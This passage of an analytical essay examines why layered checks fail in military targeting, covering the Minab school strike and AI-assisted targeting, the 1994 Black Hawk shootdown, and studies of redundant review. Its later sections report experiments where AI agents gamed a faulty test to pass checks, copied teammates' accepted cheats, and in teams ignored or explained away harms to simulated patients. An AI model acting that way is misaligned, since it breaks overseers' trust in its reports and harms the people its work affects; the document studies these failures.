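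The table uses a hypothetical case to illustrate the advantage of a separate source. Five in every 1,000 targets are civilian buildings with an outdated military label, and reviewers who rely on the label can't detect this. An analyst with a new image catches four of five such errors, and two analysts with different images miss errors independently.

| Checks | Wrongly labelled buildings approved, per 1,000 targets |
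|---|---|
| One reviewer who relies on the label | 5 |
| Three reviewers who rely on the label | 5 |
| Ten reviewers who rely on the label | 5 |
| Three such reviewers and one analyst with a new image | 1 |
| Three such reviewers and two analysts with new images | 0.2 |

Even an analyst who misses one error in five is more useful against mistakes of this kind than ten excellent reviewers who never look beyond the label. In the beta-factor model, those reviewers share 100% of their failures on such mistakes. They can still catch other mistakes, such as choosing too large a bomb.

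### Why later reviews could miss the error

The wrong label could mislead every later reviewer, as in the earlier example of a clinic mistaken for a barracks. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the agency's outdated classification would not have revealed the mistake, and that the strike could have seemed proportionate to planners who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility.

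The optional vetting step might have helped. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this target. To help, vetting would have needed fresh evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong classification, so asking the same agency to confirm it from the same database would have added little.

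The UN mission concluded that the missiles were meant to hit the school building. If so, the guidance worked, and more accurate missiles would not have saved the school. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes, in which every component meets its requirements, except that here the people choosing the target also had a duty to verify it.

*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the UN mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it sufficiently. The accounts that rely on American officials focus instead on the outdated entry. These explanations could both be true. Even an accurate report that a commander was at "the base" would not have confirmed that the school was still part of it.

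The number of missiles is also in dispute. Just Security describes three hits on the compound, while the UN mission found that two struck the school, the second on an upper floor where children had moved. The published accounts don't establish whether a single order released all the missiles. If it did, there was no check between them. If someone made a separate decision after the first hit, that person had a chance to use evidence that didn't come from the database.

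The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that an entry this old is hard to reconcile with that duty, given that ordinary satellite images showed the school. It considers a war-crimes prosecution unlikely, because nobody in the chain appeared to know that the building was a school. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking recklessly. AP reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

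### The check after a strike

An error in a shared database can lead to more than one wrong strike, so finding it quickly can prevent others. The American military normally assesses damage in three stages. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two within a week and that these indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant images and other intelligence. That stage had not begun by early July.

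A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but another source said that both could have run at the same time. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

Restricting the findings can protect witnesses and keep an investigation fair, but a command could still correct its data immediately, before deciding who was to blame. It could tell every user that entries without recent verification had contributed to a wrong strike, and leave out the names of the people involved. After the 1979 false alarm, NORAD knew within minutes that the attack was not real, and it could then work to keep test data out of the live system. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake at Minab had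 happened.

### What is known about AI's role

The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Those reports don't establish that Claude suggested the school.

Reports in September 2026 of a chain of failures trace back to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) attributes to Bloomberg an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon investigation, who listed outdated intelligence, the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Articles that repeat this account do not independently confirm it, just as matching screens did not confirm an attack in 1979.

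Just Security suggests that AI could have contributed if Maven imported the old classification without verifying it. Maven would not have created the error, but it might have made it look like the result of a fresh analysis. This is conjecture, and according to the same article, officials considered it unlikely that the error originated in an AI targeting tool.

An old entry, an unconnected tool and a decision to bypass warnings would be enough to explain the mistake without AI. AI could still have made those weaknesses more dangerous by producing targets faster than people could verify them. If 1,000 targets each needed half an hour of image comparison, checking them all would take 50 analysts ten hours. Ten times as many targets would need ten times as much checking, unless the command let some through unchecked.

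Replacing the people in this chain with several AI models would not by itself have prevented the error. One model could have confirmed that the coordinates matched the entry, another that the weapon suited the building, and a third that the expected harm was low. Even models from three different makers would all have been wrong if they relied on the same classification. A single model with access to the analyst's note or a recent image might have caught the error.

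The Pentagon is responding partly with more AI. The Decoder links the June launch of its AI agents to the failures found after the strike. Agents that search unconnected databases could find notes like the analyst's. But if they only make the old database faster to use, they will also spread its errors faster. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

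### Project Maven in Somalia

The American military began using Project Maven's image-recognition software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where recorded harm rose after the software was introduced.

This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The military still classifies how many strikes used the software, so Shabibi can compare periods but not strikes with and without Maven. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised civilian harm regardless of the software. The analysis is evidence against assuming that an added AI check makes strikes safer, but it is weaker evidence for any estimate of the software's effect.

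The same article gives more detail about how the checks worked in a Syrian case. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

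The software found a vehicle that people had overlooked, which is what a second sensor is for. But it detected only the vehicle, and deciding whether the people inside were enemies required different evidence. Because the observers had missed the vehicle, they could not have been watching where it came from or what its passengers were doing before the alert. The commander may have had other information that the military hasn't disclosed. Without that information, the command would have had a new target and very little evidence with which to check it.

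## Do people and AI agents check less when others also check?

Reviewers who rely on the same data can all be wrong even if they all work hard. Sagan warned that reviewers may also shirk, each working less hard because the others are there. Experiments show that people sometimes do, and that a second person can add little or nothing as a result. AI agents in teams have shown a similar tendency. Adding reviewers did not reliably correct this, but making one agent responsible for the whole result usually helped.

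### Friend or foe over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the Air Force investigation. Three layers of checks could have identified the helicopters as friendly.

The first layer was the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose controllers track everything in the area. When the Black Hawk helicopters entered the zone at 9:21, two officers labelled them as friendly on their screens and noted that both were sending identification signals, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The helicopters landed, took off again and disappeared from radar among the mountains. One controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the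 zone and another for aircraft inside it, but the first never handed the helicopters over to the second. The helicopters stayed on the first controller's radio frequency, where they couldn't hear the fighters.

About an hour after the helicopters arrived, the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact, and a controller replied that nothing was showing there. When the pilot reported it again, the controller confirmed a contact. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the AWACS was soon receiving clear identification signals from the place the pilot had reported, but nobody on board told the pilots.

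The second layer was an electronic check using the transponder that military aircraft carry to answer coded radio queries. The lead pilot tried two kinds of query without getting a usable reply. One failed because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone. Investigators never fully explained why the other failed. A missing reply doesn't identify an enemy, since it can also mean a wrong code or a faulty transponder.

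The third layer was a visual check, for which each pilot made a single pass. Investigators later judged this insufficient, according to The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New in Modern Air Warfare*. The lead pilot reported two Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had American flags on their doors, noses, bellies and fuel tanks, but the external tanks made their outline somewhat like a Hind's. The second pilot said only that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. Each pilot then destroyed one helicopter, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

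In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook explained why each layer of checks failed to stop the error. The pilots expected no friendly aircraft. According to GAO, the F-15s were supposed to enter the zone first and clear it of hostile aircraft. In practice, Army helicopters had been flying in ahead of them, but the pilots' briefing didn't include this. Several of the 19 people aboard the AWACS could have spoken up, but Snook argues that none felt obliged to act because responsibility was spread so widely.

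Snook calls the underlying process practical drift, which Princeton University Press summarises as a slow separation of practice from written procedure. Each unit adapted the rules to suit its own work, which caused no trouble until a day when the units relied on one another to follow the rules as written. An American general said afterwards that a meeting scheduled for the previous day should have kept the crews "tied in tightly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*.

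In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation more than to individual inattention. Separate radio frequencies and a wrong code would have hampered even a very alert crew, so this accident can't show how much people relax when others are also checking.

### What a second person adds

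In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané measured how the presence of other people affects a person's response to an emergency. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom until one of the other voices seemed to have a seizure. Those voices were all recordings, so the researchers could vary how many other people the student believed were listening.

| People who could help, as the student believed | Students who sought help during the seizure | Chance that at least one person in such a group would |
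|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that everyone in the group would act independently and at the same rate. On that assumption, help is no more likely with five possible helpers than with one, because each person becomes less likely to respond, which cancels the benefit of numbers. However, these students had no assigned duty to respond, and the presence of others may have less effect on officers whose job is to review strikes.

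In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had student volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flying task, alone or in pairs. They were testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted. Pairs missed the unreported problems and followed the wrong recommendations about as often as individuals did. Training that explained automation bias made volunteers less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but it didn't reduce how often they missed unreported problems.

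If one person misses 40% of such problems, two people who work independently should together miss only 16%. A pair that still misses 40% does no better than one person, but the miss rate alone doesn't show why. Both members may have checked less carefully, or both may have started from the aid's answer, which would lead them to make the same errors even if they tried as hard as ever. Closer supervision might help in the first case, and hiding the aid's answer might help in the second. Either problem could occur even under a formal two-person rule.

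### Checking with the answer in view

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's result, and primed if the second nurse knows the result and confirms it. The second F-15 pilot made a primed check, since he had heard "Hinds" before he reported what he saw.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital. Of 3,563 doses that required a double check, nurses checked 36 independently and 3,296 with the answer in view. The other 231 got an incomplete check or none. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. There were too few independent checks to determine whether they work better.

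Errors were less common when nurses chose to make a second check that the rules didn't require. People may check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. But careful nurses may ask for more checks, so the checks may not explain the difference.

A small randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018) was more encouraging, finding no sign that a partner made nurses less careful. Nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted two medication errors. With a single check, 9% of nurses caught a wrong dose and 54% caught a wrong vial. With a double check, the figures were 33% and 100%, whereas two independent checkers of the same quality would be expected to catch 17% and 79%. But the trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and people may check more carefully in a simulation than on an ordinary shift.

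A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found only three good-quality studies of double-checking medicines. One linked double-checking with fewer errors, one didn't, and the third measured only how often staff did it. The Westbrook study's most useful finding for a strike chain may be that required double checks were rarely independent. An analyst who sees an AI model's label next to the image is also primed by it, so their check isn't independent either.

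### Taking more risks behind a safeguard

Evidence on overcompensation comes mostly from road safety, and it is mixed. In a 1980s trial in Munich, some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes and the rest didn't. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others. Observers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. But Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers compensated by driving more dangerously.

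The difference may arise because drivers notice better brakes every day, whereas a seat belt matters only in a crash. If so, commanders may be more likely to propose doubtful targets when they often see a check catch mistakes. This is speculation, since neither study involved people who review one another's decisions.

### AI agents that leave it to the team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers.

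The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

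With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. When the task was to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testers therefore can't predict how safely a model will work in a team on one task by watching it work alone or in a team on a different task.

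Part of this gap comes from a different balance between two errors. Programs that discharge more sick patients also treat fewer healthy ones, so the teams saved money. For a military command, though, it would be serious if false approvals rose without anyone having ordered that change, even if false refusals fell.

To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents did. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part, and they more often ignored a problem, explained it away or left it to someone else.

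Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so diffusion of responsibility accounts for about 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

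| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain in cases caught over an ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and with authority to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, stated what the whole system had to achieve. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious in their own parts. The safety lead and the document together were the most reliable combination, even in the worst tenth of runs. The group chat's average gain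 was not statistically significant.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether the researchers used separate reviewers, had programmers review one another, or had the manager review the work. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety also failed, but giving that responsibility to only one of them usually worked.

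All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently. Each programmer on a team also built a different part, so the experiment is closer to the earlier example of the rescheduled warehouse strike, where nobody was responsible for the question that mattered, than to two officers answering the same question. The added reviewers' failure is more direct evidence about redundant checks.

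### Copying what a check has accepted

Mistakes that a check misses can also affect later work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

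Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

A good reviewer did not fully prevent cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but that they also learn from the record a method that passes the test, which remains useful after a rejection. A command that keeps rejected strike proposals in a shared file might therefore teach its planning agents how to write more of them.

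This resembles Snook's practical drift, because a tolerated departure from the rules becomes normal practice. It also makes the usual estimate of a check's value less reliable. If a check wrongly approves one proposal in 1,000 and other agents then copy that proposal, the check will receive many more proposals of the kind it has already wrongly approved.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When one cheat appeared in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. In a separate comparison, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. An AI agent that objects to a target would therefore need to warn the others before the target is approved.

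The cheating did not always last. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but none cheated on the second problem. In a different experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore limit the spread of cheating.

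Models also differed in how they responded to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments used only programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often cheating would start by itself in a military system.

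### Human approval at machine speed

American commanders present human approval as the final safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. But if the human approver accepts every proposal, an AI system meant only to support those steps in effect makes the decision.

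The approver is prone to the problems found in the experiments because the AI system's answer is already on the screen and the approver knows that others have reviewed the target. Faster software also removes some informal chances to notice an error. In a demonstration of Maven reported by KTVZ, Stanley said that people had previously moved detections by hand through "eight or nine systems". That was slow, but someone handled each detection several times.

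Better AI may make approvers less careful. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, cites an argument by John Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. Whether total errors rise depends on how much the system improves. Suppose 2% of its proposed targets are wrong and the approver catches half of those, so 1% of proposals become wrong strikes. If the system's error rate falls to 1.5% but the approver catches only a fifth of the errors, wrong strikes rise to 1.2% of proposals. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, wrong strikes can't exceed 0.5% of proposals, even if the approver catches nothing.

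Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a hearing that day, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), cited concern about the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" and listed witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others.

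Michael Santoro, a professor of management, also doubts last-minute approval, but concludes that control belongs mainly in the design stage. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives and then see one. They have to judge the van by its movements, the time of day and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can build them into a model. He adds that a tired operator under pressure may do no better than a model in a situation that is too new for it.

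Any rule for attacking vans will miss some threats and kill some innocent people. Santoro also argues that how to balance these errors is a question of values, which political and military leaders should settle in advance so that the balance doesn't vary with each operator's nerves. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's model, in which the best number of approvals depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Operators would still watch the system for unusual patterns and step in if it went wrong, but they would not be the main safeguard on each target.

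Supporters of human approval at the moment of decision reply that some judgements should stay with a person. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that AI's weaknesses become unacceptable risks when a system helps to decide whether to kill someone. It warns that federal law doesn't clearly prevent weapons from selecting and attacking people "without real human control". Americans for Responsible Innovation says the signatories include a former general counsel of the Army and a former Pentagon director of AI policy. On this view, an approver has control only if they have enough time and information to make a genuine judgement before signing.

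In practice, the two sides differ most over information. Santoro's criticism of operators who know no more than the system does is strong. But people sometimes know more, like the analyst who had noted the change at the school in Minab. An approver with access to that note could have stopped the strike, but an operator watching for unusual patterns probably would not have, because a strike based on one outdated entry looks like all the others.

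Control through design also needs testing, but the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. Santoro relies on a Pentagon directive that requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A January 2026 memo apparently removed that requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

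Santoro would hold engineers, procurement officers and commanders responsible according to what each knew and did. That requires records of how a decision was made. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

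A command could combine the two approaches by having software block clear violations and giving people more time for the remaining cases. At ten minutes a target, one approver can review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, so reviewing 1,000 in a shift would take 21 approvers. If the software sent only the most doubtful 5% to a person, one approver could review nearly all 50, but any mistake the software didn't flag would get through. Also sending approvers a random sample of the other targets would give them a chance to find such mistakes. Planting wrong targets, as in the test based on Bunn's mock attacks, would show whether the approvers are still checking.
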